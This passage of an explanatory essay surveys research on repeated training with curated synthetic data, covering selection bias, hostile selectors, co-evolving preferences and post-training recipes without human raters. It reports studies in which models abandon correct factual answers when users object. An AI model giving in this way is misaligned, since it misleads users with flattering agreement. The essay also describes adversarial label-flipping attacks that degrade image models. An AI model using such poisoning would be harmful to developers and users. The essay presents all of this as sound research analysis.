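Ferbach and colleagues prove that the end point is the same for any K of at least 2. For large K the argument is short. Write w for e^r. One round of selection changes the average of w from E[w] to E[w²]/E[w], which equals

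E[w] + Var(w) / E[w]

The average therefore rises in every round by an amount that depends on how much the outputs differ in reward. Because w has a maximum, the increases must shrink towards zero, and so must the variance. In the end, the model produces only outputs with the highest reward that the first model could reach. Outputs that tie for that reward keep their original proportions, so a selector who is indifferent between two styles does not eliminate either. In the table, the variance rises for two rounds before it falls, so a developer who checked early could conclude that variety was growing.

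The proof assumes that every model reproduces its training data perfectly. This leaves out the sampling errors that cause collapse when nobody selects the outputs, so the proof can't show that selection repairs them. It does show that selection is another way to lose variety. In practice, selection and sampling errors would probably reinforce each other, since a finite sample is likely to miss an answer that selection has made rare.

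The researchers illustrated the theory with an image model trained on 50,000 small pictures in ten classes, from the CIFAR-10 dataset. In each of ten rounds, the model generated 50,000 images and a selection process kept 2,500. An image classifier supplied the rewards in place of people. When it rewarded images for looking like aeroplanes, the model eventually produced almost only aeroplanes.

In another run, the classifier rewarded any image that it could classify confidently, whatever the class. Some classes are easier to recognise than others, and the frequencies of the ten classes kept moving further apart. A person who picks the clearest picture could have the same effect without preferring any subject.

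### What real data changes

Developers rarely train on selected output alone. Ferbach and colleagues also study a version in which every round mixes in reference data, a fixed body of data that is usually human-made. If a share s of the training data consists of selected outputs, the rest comes from the reference data:

new model = (1 − s) · reference data + s · selected outputs

This sets a minimum frequency for every kind of answer in the reference data. If half the data are reference data, that minimum is half the answer's original frequency. In the three-answer example with large K, the process settles within about five rounds at 37% for A, 17% for B and 46% for C. Selection alone would have left only C.

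The reference data prevent extinction but do not restore the original balance. Answer C is still 46 times as common as it was in the human data. Ferbach and colleagues prove that, without selection, mixing in real data can bring the models back to the best available fit to those data, provided that they start close enough to it and the share of generated data is not too large. With selection, even a model that matches the original data moves away from them unless all outputs have the same reward. *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse* (2026) describes mixing in real data as a partial remedy that does not fully restore diversity.

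Two further theorems describe the compromise. The average of e^r always stays above its starting level, so selection continues to improve the output by the selector's standard. And if the selected share s is below 1/K, the KL divergence from the reference data can never exceed

−log(1 − (K − 1) · s / (1 − s))

The limit is 0.69 when choices are between two outputs and a third of the data is selected. When choices are among four, the theorem applies only if less than a quarter of the data is selected. The three-answer example falls outside this condition and still settles, so the condition is probably stricter than necessary. *Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation* (2025) later proved that the mixed process converges to a fixed point when K is very large, which Ferbach and colleagues had not shown.

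The researchers repeated the image run that rewarded confident classification, this time with real pictures making up two thirds of the data. The ten classes stayed roughly equal in size, and the average reward rose and then levelled off.

The reference data must keep their share of the training data in every round. Gerstgrasser and colleagues found that adding new data to the old data, instead of replacing the old data, prevents collapse when nobody selects among the outputs. In *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse*, Qiao, Du and colleagues (2026) prove that this protection fails when each round keeps only the outputs closest to a single target. In their model, the data follow a bell curve and every round adds as many selected samples as there were originals. After nine rounds the originals are a tenth of the total, and their share keeps shrinking. The average moves to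 the target and the variance falls to zero, though the variance falls as a power of the number of rounds, much more slowly than when each round replaces the data.

They also tested selection on images, dividing real pictures unevenly among ten parties and using each party's lopsided collection as the standard for choosing generated ones. On CIFAR-10, two of three existing selection methods did worse than random selection, scoring 115 and 116 against 106 on the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which measures how much a set of generated images differs from a set of real ones. The training pool contained none of the original pictures, so the test shows the harm that a narrow standard can do, but not how well old data would have limited that harm.

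### Early gains that do not last

Ferbach and colleagues judge a model by the selector's rewards. Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, instead assume that there is a truth for the model to learn and that the selector has an imperfect idea of it. They find that selection reduces the random error in a model's estimates but adds the selector's bias.

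The paper's simplest case is a model that has to learn one number, the average of some measurements. Suppose the true average is 0 and measurements typically vary by 1 in either direction. The first model has seen few real measurements and estimates the average as −1. It generates many measurements around −1, and the selector keeps only those between −1 and 2, the range it considers plausible. The next model takes the average of what is left, generates new measurements around it, and so on.

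| Round | Model's estimate | Distance from the truth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | −0.21 | 0.21 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| 3 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 4 | 0.39 | 0.39 |
| Limit | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The model gets much better for two rounds. It then passes the true value and gets worse, because it is moving towards 0.5, the middle of the range that the selector accepts. Yi and colleagues call this point the selector's "knowledge center". The final model is better than the first but worse than the model from round 2. If the first model had started at 0.2, selection would have made it worse in the end.

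They prove that the same pattern holds for linear regression if the number of selected examples grows without limit. A stricter selector makes the model move faster, but neither a stricter selector nor more generated data changes where it ends up. If the selector's range is centred on the truth, the model converges to the truth, though this still takes many rounds.

The proof only works if the selector rejects errors in both directions. If it rejects only values that are too high, the estimate drifts downwards without limit. Similarly, people who discard every answer that seems too short but never one that seems too long could cause a model's answers to keep getting longer.

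Yi and colleagues tested the theory on handwritten digits. They trained an image generator on only 500 real digits, then retrained it for 40 rounds on its own output. A second neural network, trained to tell real digits from generated ones, chose the most realistic 10% of the generated images for each digit. The images degraded severely without this selection but became sharp with it, reaching an FID of 21.17, close to the 17.56 of a generator trained on all 60,000 real digits.

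The selecting network had learned from those 60,000 digits, so the generator recovered some of what the real data contained through the selector. When the researchers trained the selector on fewer real digits, the generator's improvement stopped early or turned into a decline. When they gave the generator all 60,000 digits from the start, selection still prevented the severe decline but no longer improved the generator, because the selector had learned from no data that the generator lacked.

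Yi and colleagues also tested how well the generator accounted for real digits it had not seen, using a standard error score for this kind of model. As the theory predicts, the score improved at first, for 10 to 15 rounds, and then worsened. It ended at about 111, compared with 92 for the generator trained on all the real data. The FID continued to improve and the digits kept looking better, but the model captured less of the variety in how people write them, partly because the selector tended to reject digits that were hard to generate.

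To test this on language, the researchers fine-tuned SmolLM2, a model with 135 million parameters, on an eighth of a large set of news summaries. In each of 15 rounds, the model summarised the articles again, and a program kept the eighth of its summaries that shared the most words with the human-written ones. The model's score rose for several rounds and then levelled off. Without selection, the score fluctuated around its starting value. As in the test by Feng and colleagues, the researchers used the same word-overlap measure to select summaries and to score the model, so the experiment could not have revealed a bias in the measure.

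### Does selected text stay close to human writing?

Scores for summaries or realism do not measure changes in the language itself. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, tracked several features of grammar over ten generations of machine-written text. In each generation, a 7-billion-parameter model wrote 50,000 passages, and the researchers fine-tuned a fresh copy of the original base model on the passages they kept. They kept every passage in one condition, a random 70% in another, and the best 70% in a third. A larger, 13-billion-parameter model chose the best passages, judging whether a reader could answer questions from the passage, whether it was consistent and whether its meaning survived summarising.

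The table shows two of the features for Llama 2. The first is the share of regular forms among 200 English verbs. The second is how reliably sentences with similar meanings have similar structures, where a higher score means more systematic.

| Feature | Human-written text | Generation 10, no selection | Generation 10, best 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular verb forms | 0.61 | 0.87 | 0.71 |
| Systematic structure | 0.43 | 0.31 | 0.48 |

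Without selection, the text lost many of its irregular verbs, and by the third generation forms like "wringed" had replaced "wrung". Selecting for quality reduced the loss of irregular forms from 43% to 15%. It also kept sentence structure systematic, whereas keeping a random 70% of the text did not, so the benefit came from the selector's judgement rather than the smaller amount of text.

On both features, however, the selected text ended up more orderly than human writing. The selector rewarded passages that communicate clearly, and regular verbs and predictable sentences don't make a passage less clear. A developer who checked only whether the text was useful would have found little wrong with it.

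That may explain why practitioners worry less about collapse than theorists do. Lambert, in *Synthetic Data & Distillation*, associates collapse in practice with training on unfiltered, repetitive output from a single model. Filtering strictly, using several different source models, removing duplicates and including some human data largely prevent it, and Lambert considers it safe to use synthetic data at scale. This is good evidence that the models keep working, but weaker evidence that their writing stays as varied, which ordinary performance tests do not measure.

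### Would people select better?

None of these experiments used people as selectors. They used programs with access to the correct answers, measures of word overlap, image classifiers or other language models, and Guo and colleagues leave human evaluators to future work. Human work was still used in the professional summaries that served as a standard and the handwritten digits that trained a selector. The theories allow for human selectors, but the only examples of people selecting on a large scale are Midjourney's users and similar cases, which nobody has run as a controlled experiment over many generations of models.

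A selector who is correct 84% of the time, on right and wrong answers alike, has a breakdown point of 0.84. Human raters predict what most people prefer with about that accuracy, as estimated from their agreement rates. But people can prefer an answer without knowing whether it is true, so 0.84 is only a rough guide to the breakdown point for human selectors.

In the experiment by Wen and colleagues, people judged a model's arguments under time pressure. Before the model's RLHF training on Chatbot Arena votes, the evaluators accepted 47% of its wrong answers. If about half of its answers were wrong, their overall error rate implies that they accepted 65% of the right ones, for a breakdown point of 0.58. After the training, they accepted 70% of the wrong answers and about 74% of the right ones. The breakdown point fell to 0.51, so selection by these people would have been hardly better than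 no selection. Conditions in the experiment were unusually hard, but the calculation shows that a selector's accuracy can fall when the model learns to write for that selector.

People would select better with more time and better tools, and they may be the best judges of taste, but even flawless human selectors would not reproduce human data. Human writing includes many dull, clumsy and eccentric things that people had reason to write but few readers would pick out of four options, whereas selected output contains only the machine-written options somebody liked best. The results of Ferbach, Yi and their colleagues agree that selection can prevent decay over repeated training, and can even make a model better than the one it started from, but gradually replaces the distribution of human writing with the selectors' preferences. Only adding human writing in every round limits that replacement,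 and the results so far assume that the selectors' preferences are shared, sincere and unchanging.

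## What if the people who select are biased, hostile or changed by the models?

The most favourable proofs about repeated selection leave out that real selectors disagree and make mistakes. Some selectors may want the model to fail, and others may come to like whatever models show them. Models also train on each other's output.

### Selectors who disagree or make mistakes

*Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation* adds a random amount ε to the shared reward r, to represent both slips and differences in taste. When selectors see many candidates, the random amounts average out. Each round then multiplies an output's probability by

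Q = the average of e^(r + ε)

and rescales the total to 100%. Without reference data, the process still converges, and the final model produces only the outputs with the highest Q.

Those outputs may not be the ones that most people prefer. Suppose that everyone gives answer A 1 point, while 80% of people give answer B 0 points and the other 20% give it 3. Q is then 2.7 for A and 4.8 for B. The odds of B grow by a factor of about 1.8 in every round until A disappears, although 80% of people prefer A.

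This outcome depends on how the theory represents disagreement. The theory draws a new random amount for every candidate, as if a different person had scored each one. That describes careless mistakes better than lasting differences in taste. If each person instead compares all the candidates by their own scores, the same numbers give a stable mixture of about 81% A and 19% B. So lasting disagreement can preserve variety that a single shared taste would remove.

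Training only on selected output is also unstable, because a slight change in the rewards can completely change the final model. If two answers have equal rewards and one gains 0.01 points, its odds grow by 1% every round, and it eventually replaces the other.

Enough reference data removes this instability. Suppose two models differ in a fraction d of their outputs. A selector who sees K candidates from each model sees different candidates at most K · d of the time. If selected outputs make up a share s of the training data, the next two models differ in at most s · K · d of their outputs. The difference shrinks whenever s is below 1/K, so reference data must make up more than half of the training data when selectors see two candidates, and more than 75% when they see four. With two candidates and a selected share of 40%, the difference falls by at least a fifth in every round.

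It is an open question whether the process converges with less reference data, except when K is very large. Then any positive share is enough, as long as the reference data include some of the highest-scoring outputs. These results are purely theoretical.

### Selectors who want the model to fail

Wei and Zhang (2025), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data*, consider a company that pays people to choose badly on a rival's service. Let h be the share of hostile selectors. Write w for e^r under the honest selectors' rewards and v for the same quantity under the hostile selectors' rewards. With many candidates, one round changes the average of w by

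(1 − h) · Var(w) / E[w] + h · Cov(w, v) / E[v]

The first term, the improvement due to honest selectors, is never negative. If hostile selectors tend to favour the same outputs as honest ones, the covariance in the second term is positive and the model still improves. If the covariance is negative, the model may not improve.

Suppose honest selectors score a good answer 1 point above a bad one, and 20% of selectors are hostile and pick the bad answer whenever they can. If selectors see two candidates at a time, the good answer wins 58% of the pairs that contain one of each, and it eventually replaces the bad one. If they see many candidates, a hostile selector can always find a bad one, and the good answer settles at about 68% of the output. Showing more candidates speeds up selection but also gives hostile selectors more influence.

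Wei and Zhang tested attacks on an image generator in which a program chose a fifth of the preference labels to reverse. The rewards ranked the ten CIFAR-10 classes, with aeroplanes first. After one round, the average reward was 6.36 with honest selection and between 5.47 and 5.65 under the various attacks, close to the 5.5 that an even mix of classes would score. Over further rounds, one attack led the model to produce mainly the three lowest-ranked classes. Reversing a random fifth of the labels did less harm, although the results varied between runs.

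These attacks did more damage than the 20% of hostile selectors in the example above. One likely reason is that they reversed the labels of the most influential comparisons, and a reward model trained on those labels then scored other images wrongly too.

Real data gave only partial protection. When the researchers mixed real images into each round, the class proportions moved towards those of the real data but not towards what honest users wanted. Wei and Zhang conclude that a limited amount of real data does not defend against hostile selection. They do prove a lower bound on the average reward, which rises as the share of real data grows. In this case, real data keeps the model close to human-made examples but does not make it follow honest human judgement.

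A developer could also discard selectors whose choices look unusual, but this would remove sincere people with minority tastes. It might also miss attackers, because the attacks included a penalty that kept the false preferences close to the real ones.

### Models that train on each other's output

*When and How Human Curation Backfires* (Zhang, Wei and Zhang, 2026) studies two models that each train on a mixture of real data, their own output and the other model's output. People select part of the generated data. The paper proves that the pair settles into a single stable state if both models use enough real data, then works out how this state changes when one model receives more selected data.

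The direct influence of more selection on one model is the effect on that model's alignment, meaning the average reward its own users would give its output. The crossed influence is the effect on the other model's alignment with its users. More selection improves alignment for a single isolated model. With two models, the change also affects the second model, which then affects the first in a different way.

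For example, suppose one model writes captions, a second draws pictures from them, and the first then trains on captions for those pictures. Users want accurate captions, but the ones they select also tend to be longer. More selection directly makes captions 1 unit more accurate and 3 units longer. If each extra unit of length then lowers accuracy by half a unit through its effect on the pictures, the captions end up half a unit less accurate than before. The paper has its own text-and-image example of such a reversal, but it is less convincing because repeated training with its numbers never settles at the calculated state.

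An experiment with two CIFAR-10 image models, one rewarded for warm colours and the other for cool ones, provides better evidence. Each trained on 8,000 images per round, half real and half selected. The researchers then added 2,000 selected images to the warm model's data, which raised its selected share from 50% to 60%. The warm model's reward rose in the settings where at most 30% of its generated data came from the cool model, but fell in a setting where it relied more on the cool model. The addition also harmed the cool model when that model took all its selected images from the warm one.

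The rewards were crude, and many images became almost a single colour. Zhang and colleagues describe the experiments as stress tests and existence proofs. One such case refutes the claim that more selection always helps, but it does not show how often selection backfires.

A developer's usual tests might not reveal this kind of influence. In another experiment, two small language models, one for summarising and one for paraphrasing, were trained entirely on each other's selected output. Their scores on their own tasks barely changed, but each scored higher when tested on the other's inputs.

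Sharing data also makes models more alike, even when nobody selects the outputs. In *Stability and Diversity of Networked Self-Consuming Generative Ecosystems*, Wei, Zhang and Zhang (2026) derive how much of the difference between models remains in a network. Suppose each model trains half on its own real data and half on a pool to which all models contribute equally. Each model's average output then lies halfway between the average of its own data and the common average, so the variance between the models' averages is a quarter of what it would be without sharing. In tests with four image models trained on different classes, adding more links between the models and using more generated data generally reduced the differences between them.

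### People who come to like what they see

Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, let preferences change too. They describe each output by a list of features, such as how strongly it resembles each of ten kinds of object. A matching list describes people's preferences, and an output earns a high reward when the two lists agree. Every round has two updates. The model first trains on a mixture of reference data and selected outputs, as before, and people's preferences then change:

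new preferences = (1 − a) · old preferences + a · average features of the new model's outputs

The second update moves people's preferences a fraction a of the way towards what the model now produces.

Without reference data, changes in the model's outputs and in people's preferences reinforce each other. Selection makes a preferred option more common, people come to like it more because they see it more, and the next selection favours it more strongly. Any option can therefore win permanently if it starts far enough ahead.

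An option can win in this way even if people like it less at first. Suppose A makes up 90% of the output and B 10%, and people initially score B 0.1 points higher. If preferences never changed, B would overtake A after 22 rounds and eventually replace it. Now suppose each round moves the gap in scores a tenth of the way towards the gap in the options' shares of output. A's share first falls to 89%, but people prefer A after two rounds, and its share passes 99% in round 11.

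The formal proof of this lock-in covers only a narrow set of cases. When the options have no features in common, it applies only if the leading option already supplies more than 87.5% of the output and people's preferences are already close to that option. The example above shows that lock-in can also happen outside those limits.

Reference data can lead two runs that begin with different models and preferences to the same outcome, because both runs have the same reference data in every training set. If selected outputs make up a small enough share of the training examples, the differences between the runs shrink in each round until both reach the same state. However, at the settings used in the experiments, the proof of this applies only if that share is less than about 1 in 10 billion. The experiments used 10%, so the evidence for a single outcome at realistic shares comes from the experiments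 and not from the proof.

### Tests on images and news text

In the main image test, a program simulated people who at first preferred only aeroplanes. Over 20 rounds of training on selected images alone, aeroplanes rose from about 10% of the output to more than 95%. When the initial preference was for cats, cats came to dominate the output instead. When real images made up 90% of the data, the output stayed close to an even mix of classes in both cases.

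These tests provide little evidence about changing preferences, because a was only 0.01 and preferences hardly moved. The output also started balanced, so a fixed preference for aeroplanes would have led to the same winner. When preferences changed faster, aeroplanes took over more slowly, because the balanced output at first weakened the preference for them. A better test would start with a common option that people like slightly less than a rare one.

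The simulated people were also unusually consistent. Initially, the odds that they would pick an aeroplane over another object were about 148 to 1. When the researchers reduced those odds to 2.7 to 1, the classes stayed close to balanced for all 20 rounds. Real raters pick the generally preferred answer about 84% of the time, which is odds of about 5 to 1. Even the strongest lock-in was much slower than in theory, where one round with many candidates and perfect imitation would have raised the share of aeroplanes from 10% to 94%.

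Wei and colleagues repeated the test with GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters, and news texts on four topics. When the initial preference was for sport and there was no reference data, sport made up more than 90% of the output by round 10. A preference for science and technology had a similar effect. Adding real text reduced the lock-in, but the topic shares fluctuated, and GPT-2 did not reproduce an equal mix of topics even when it trained only on real text. In one run with 90% real text, split equally among the topics, only 12% of the output was world news. A language model can therefore lose part of its reference data through poor imitation as well as through selection.

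The choice of reference data matters as well as the amount. In one image test, the researchers wanted frogs, horses, ships and trucks each to stay above 8% of the output while people preferred aeroplanes. They compared reference data split evenly across all ten classes with reference data that was 97% frogs, horses, ships and trucks.

| Reference data | Share of training data | Frogs | Horses | Ships | Trucks |
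|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even mix | 50% | 6.7% | 7.7% | 5.9% | 6.7% |
| Even mix | 80% | 11.2% | 11.3% | 9.7% | 10.5% |
| Mostly the four classes | 33% | 8.4% | 11.3% | 8.8% | 9.2% |

The targeted mix met the goal with much less reference data. But it contained no birds, cats, deer or dogs, so it protected only the classes the researchers had listed. A developer using this method for text would have to know in advance which styles or views were at risk.

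### Do people's preferences change in practice?

Experiments provide evidence that AI changes what people write and think. Wei and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Abdulhai and colleagues in which writing with a language model altered the tone, vocabulary and meaning of people's text. They also cite an experiment in which biased writing assistants shifted users' later opinions on the subject they had written about. In a 2024 study, Doshi and Hauser found that generative AI made individual work more creative but reduced the variety of work across people.

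These findings support different parts of the theory. The loss of variety means that new human writing can become more uniform, and so less useful as reference data. But people may accept a suggested sentence without coming to prefer such sentences. The shift in opinions is closer to what the theory assumes, although an opinion about a subject is different from a preference for certain answers. The flattering models in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues also changed people's opinions, though about their own conflicts.

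The direction of the change is also uncertain. The psychological research cited in *Verbalized Sampling* suggests that people like familiar things more, as the theory assumes. But people can turn against familiar wording, as Juzek and Ward's participants may have done with "nuanced". If people in the two-option example tired of common outputs as quickly as they came to like them in the original version, the options would return to an even split instead of locking in.

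The speed of change matters just as much. In the same example, A still wins if preferences move 1% of the way in each round, but loses if they move 0.1%. The studies of writing assistants do not give this rate, because they measure the effect of using a tool rather than how preferences change between model versions. Wei and colleagues chose the rates in their experiments without estimating them from people.

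In all of these experiments on repeated training, programs made the selections, mostly using a simple score for an object, a colour or a topic. The experiments are good evidence that the feedback loops can occur in real trained models, despite imperfect learning and limited data, but weak evidence about how fast or how often they would occur with large models, whose users judge many qualities at once and also read text from other sources. Researchers could measure the change in people directly by asking the same participants to judge a fixed set of answers before and after months of using a model. Any consistent shift in their judgments beyond that of a similar group who had not used the model would reflect a change in their preferences.

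## How much of the feedback still comes from people?

The experiments on repeated selection used programs in place of people, and developers increasingly do the same when they train real models. In 2022, human raters made every comparison used to train InstructGPT, but a developer can now turn a base model into a finished assistant without asking anyone to compare two answers.

### From raters to checkers and teachers

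*Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey* (Lambert and Timbers, 2026) traces the change through published recipes. The table shows what guided each model's training after its first supervised fine-tuning.

| Model | Date | Main training signal |
|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | March 2022 | One reward model trained on human comparisons |
| Llama 2 | July 2023 | Several rounds with two reward models, for helpfulness and safety |
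| Llama 3 | July 2024 | Six rounds in which a reward model picks answers to imitate, followed by DPO |
| Tülu 3 | November 2024 | DPO, then verifiable rewards |
| DeepSeek R1 | January 2025 | Mostly verifiable rewards |
| MiMo Flash V2 | January 2026 | About six specialist models that teach one general model |

Models had begun to replace human raters before verifiable rewards became the main stage of training. GPT-4o scored the answers for Tülu 3's preference pairs at a cost of about $10,000, according to *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025).

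The method behind MiMo Flash V2, from the Chinese company Xiaomi, is called multi-teacher on-policy distillation. Developers first train a specialist model, or teacher, for each field, such as mathematics or programming. A general model, the student, then writes its own answers, and the relevant teacher scores every token. Lambert gives the score as

log(token's probability under the teacher) − log(token's probability under the student)

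If the student gave a token a probability of 10% and the teacher gives it 40%, the score is 1.39, and training makes the token more likely. If the teacher gives it 2.5%, the score is −1.39. The teacher scores every token this way, while a rater choosing between two whole answers supplies at most one bit. But any human judgement in the teacher's scores reaches the student only through what the teacher learned in its own training.

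Lambert and Timbers suggest that the method spread because, when one model is trained on several fields at once, improving it in one field eventually makes it worse in another. Separate teams can also work on separate teachers. DeepSeek V4 and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra each used more than ten teachers. Some 2026 recipes don't follow this pattern. MAI-Thinking-1 went through several stages of reinforcement learning, and Kimi K2.5 had a single stage covering both text and images.

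Published recipes probably understate the role of people. Lambert reports that leading companies still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage, so they have little reason to describe it in detail. Nvidia has continued to mix human comparisons bought from the data company Scale AI with model-generated labels.

### Olmo 3, a recipe without raters

The developers of Olmo 3 publish their data, so one can count who or what supplied each signal. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes about 260,000 preference pairs for the Instruct version, which Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) divide into three groups in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*. For 125,000 pairs, the developers took one answer from a large model, Qwen3 32B, and one from a much smaller model, Qwen3 0.6B, and assumed the large model's was better. For another 125,000, GPT-4.1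 judged answers from a pool of 23 models. The remaining 10,000 were longer conversations, whose final replies also came from a stronger and a weaker model.

The last stage was reinforcement learning on about 172,000 prompts.

| Type of prompt | Share of prompts | What sets the reward |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 37% | A program compares the answer with a reference answer |
| Precise instructions | 22% | A program checks each requirement, such as a word limit |
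| Programming | 12% | A program runs the code on test cases |
| General chat | 29% | Qwen3 32B gives a score from 0 to 1 |

Programs therefore set the reward for about 71% of the prompts, and a language model set it for the rest. Models also wrote many of the programming tests. The developers had a model write a solution to each problem, ran the tests on it, and kept the problem if the solution passed more than 80% of them. They deleted the tests that the solution failed. Where the solution was wrong, this would have removed correct tests.

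The developers also dropped the KL penalty from reinforcement learning, which they describe as common practice. They report that this did not cause over-optimisation. However, the objective no longer penalises the model for moving away from its starting point, and that penalty was one of RLHF's ties to human writing.

### How a model learns from the gap between two others

The pairs from Qwen3 32B and Qwen3 0.6B are based on delta learning. Geng and colleagues propose that a model can improve by training on pairs in which one answer is better than the other, even if the better answer is no better than the model's own. The difference, or delta, indicates how the model should change.

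They illustrated this with a deliberately trivial goal, the number of bold section headings in an answer. A small Llama model averaged 5.9 headings per answer. They then trained it in several ways on answers with two or three headings.

| Training | Headings per answer afterwards |
|---|---|
| None | 5.9 |
| Imitate answers with three headings | 4.4 |
| Prefer three headings to two | 81.1 |
| Prefer two headings to three | 1.1 |
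| Prefer one answer with three headings to another with three | 6.1 |

Training the model to imitate the data moved it towards using three headings, but training it to prefer three headings to two made it use far more than any example in the data, until it was turning nearly every word into a heading.

The reweighting formula explains the overshoot. Let S(y) be the probability that the stronger model writes answer y, and W(y) the probability that the weaker model does. Suppose that a pair contains answers y₁ and y₂. The odds that y₁ came from the stronger model, and so carries the "preferred" label, are

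S(y₁) · W(y₂) / (S(y₂) · W(y₁))

Under the Bradley–Terry formula, these odds equal e^(r(y₁) − r(y₂)). The reward that fits the labels is therefore r(y) = log(S(y)/W(y)), and the ideal result of training is

π*(y) = π₀(y) · (S(y) / W(y))^(1/β) / Z

Training shifts the model's own probabilities in the direction that leads from the weaker model to the stronger one, not towards the stronger model itself, and a smaller β makes the shift larger. Suppose the stronger model uses bullet points in 60% of its answers, the weaker one in 40%, and the model in training in 50%. If the answers differ in nothing else, the formula raises the trained model's share to 69% at β = 1 and to more than 99.9% at β = 0.1.

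Geng and colleagues replaced Tülu 3's preference data with pairs of answers, one from a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model and one from a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model. No model judged the pairs, and generating the answers took about 6% of the original computation. The 8-billion-parameter model they trained on these pairs matched Tülu 3 across 11 benchmarks.

Olmo 3's reasoning version shows the same contrast between preference and imitation. An early 7-billion-parameter version averaged 70.3 on ten tests. Training it further to imitate Qwen3 32B's answers lowered the average to 64.5, but using DPO instead, with those same answers as the preferred ones, raised it to 72.9. Qwen3 32B itself averaged 83.2, so in this case the model was learning from a stronger one. The developers suspect that imitation lowered the score because the model had already learned from better examples.

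A judge also needs answers that differ enough in quality. When the Olmo 3 developers first updated their older method with a better GPT judge and better answer-writing models, the results did not improve. They suspect that the answers had all become too good to differ in useful ways. The method worked once they included answers from weak models in each set and used the worst answer as the rejected one. Combining these pairs with the unjudged ones worked better than using either kind alone.

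### What else the gap contains

Two models differ in more than quality. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, calculate how much a difference in style reveals. Suppose that the stronger model shows some feature, such as a heading, in a share p of its answers and the weaker model in a share q. A program that sees only this feature can identify the preferred answer with accuracy

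1/2 + |p − q| / 2

If the shares are 95% and 15%, the program is right 90% of the time without reading the answers. The model in training can learn the same shortcut. Collecting more pairs from the same two models does not help, because the difference in style is the same in every batch. A small overall difference can also be misleading, because one model might use more headings in mathematics and fewer in programming, and a model in training can tell the two subjects apart.

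When many models write answers and a judge chooses between them, a model that uses many headings sometimes writes the preferred answer and sometimes the rejected one, which averages out much of the bias. Some bias remains if better models generally use more headings.

To test this, Curci and colleagues kept the prompts of an existing dataset, whose answers came from many models and a judge, and generated new answers with Qwen3 4B and Qwen3 0.6B. On average, the original data improved all six models they trained, while the new data made three worse and helped the others little or not at all. A seventh model, an early version of OLMo 2, gained 4.8 percentage points from the original data but lost an average of 0.1 when trained on answers from various single pairs of models. Generating answers with more than two models, without a judge, recovered part of the loss for most models.

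These results conflict with the strong result Geng and colleagues obtained from a single pair. The two teams trained different models on different prompts, so delta learning may work well in some settings and badly in others.

The bias can also involve behaviour that no single example reveals. Blank and colleagues asked models 1,000 factual questions that they could answer correctly, then objected to each answer with messages such as "That's wrong! Acknowledge the mistake". The 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model abandoned its correct answer 12% of the time after supervised fine-tuning and 32% of the time after DPO.

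The preference data contained almost nothing resembling this test. Only 4% of the examples had more than one turn, and a user corrected a fact in only 11 of about 260,000. The researchers found no case in the data of a model wrongly giving in. But Qwen3 32B, which wrote the preferred answers, gives in 22.5 times as often as Qwen3 0.6B, which wrote the rejected ones. Training only on their pairs raised the rate of giving in to 35%. Swapping the labels, so that the small model's answers were preferred, lowered it to 0.6%.

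The researchers repeated this with 15 pairs of models. The logarithm of the ratio between the two models' rates explained about three quarters of the variation in the trained models' rates. This fits the formula above, where the reward is also the logarithm of a ratio. Removing up to 60,000 suspect examples had little effect, because the signal was spread thinly across the whole dataset.

The pairs that GPT-4.1 had judged produced less than half of the increase. With Tülu 3, the original GPT-judged data slightly reduced the problem, while new pairs from the two Qwen models more than doubled it. None of these tests used human labels, but human raters might not have avoided the problem. If they preferred the more capable models' answers, they could pass on those models' tendency to give in without ever seeing an example of it.

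### Human labels compared with AI labels

Using a model as a rater became prominent in 2022 with Anthropic's Constitutional AI. People wrote a list of principles, called a constitution. A model revised its own answers to fit principles drawn from the list, and the developers fine-tuned it on the revisions. A model then compared pairs of answers against the principles, and its choices replaced human comparisons in reinforcement learning. The method gave the field the name reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). Some early work concluded that AI feedback could completely replace human feedback, although Lambert notes that this work mostly tested models on chat. Later work on a wider range of tasks got the best results by sending difficult pairs of answers to people and the rest to models.

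Much of the appeal of AI feedback is its lower cost. Lambert estimates that in 2026 one human preference label costs about $1 or more, sometimes above $10, while a label from a model such as GPT-4o costs less than one cent. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human labels are noisy but have little bias, while AI labels have little noise but more bias.

Developers can reduce noise by paying more people to label each example. If each rater is right 84% of the time and they make mistakes independently, the majority of five raters will be right about 97% of the time. Asking a model the same question five times does not help if it always picks the longer answer. Human raters also share some biases, such as a preference for longer or more confident answers, so the difference between people and models is one of degree.

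The most detailed comparison comes from Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*. They built a dataset of 26 million comparisons for training reward models, starting from public data. Their method ran in a loop:

1. People carefully labelled a small set of pairs.
2. The researchers trained a reward model on labels from other models and tested it on the human-labelled set.
3. They found its mistakes and retrieved similar pairs from the unlabelled pool.
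4. Models labelled those pairs after seeing up to eight similar examples that people had labelled.

After eight rounds, reward models and other language models filtered the rest of the data without human help.

The researchers then relabelled the human-labelled set in different ways and measured agreement with the original labels.

| Who or what labelled the pairs | Agreement on objective questions | Agreement on subjective questions |
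|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 75% | 63% |
| People without AI tools | 81% | 76% |
| Models with human guidance | 87% | 77% |
| Models with human guidance and similar human-labelled examples | 93% | 84% |

The table measures agreement with one set of labels, so its last row doesn't prove that models with some human help judge better than people do. The people who made those labels had search engines and language models to help them, which favours the methods that also use models. Labelled examples from the same set could teach a model the labelling team's habits as well as better judgement. The models working alone date from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones might well score above 75%.

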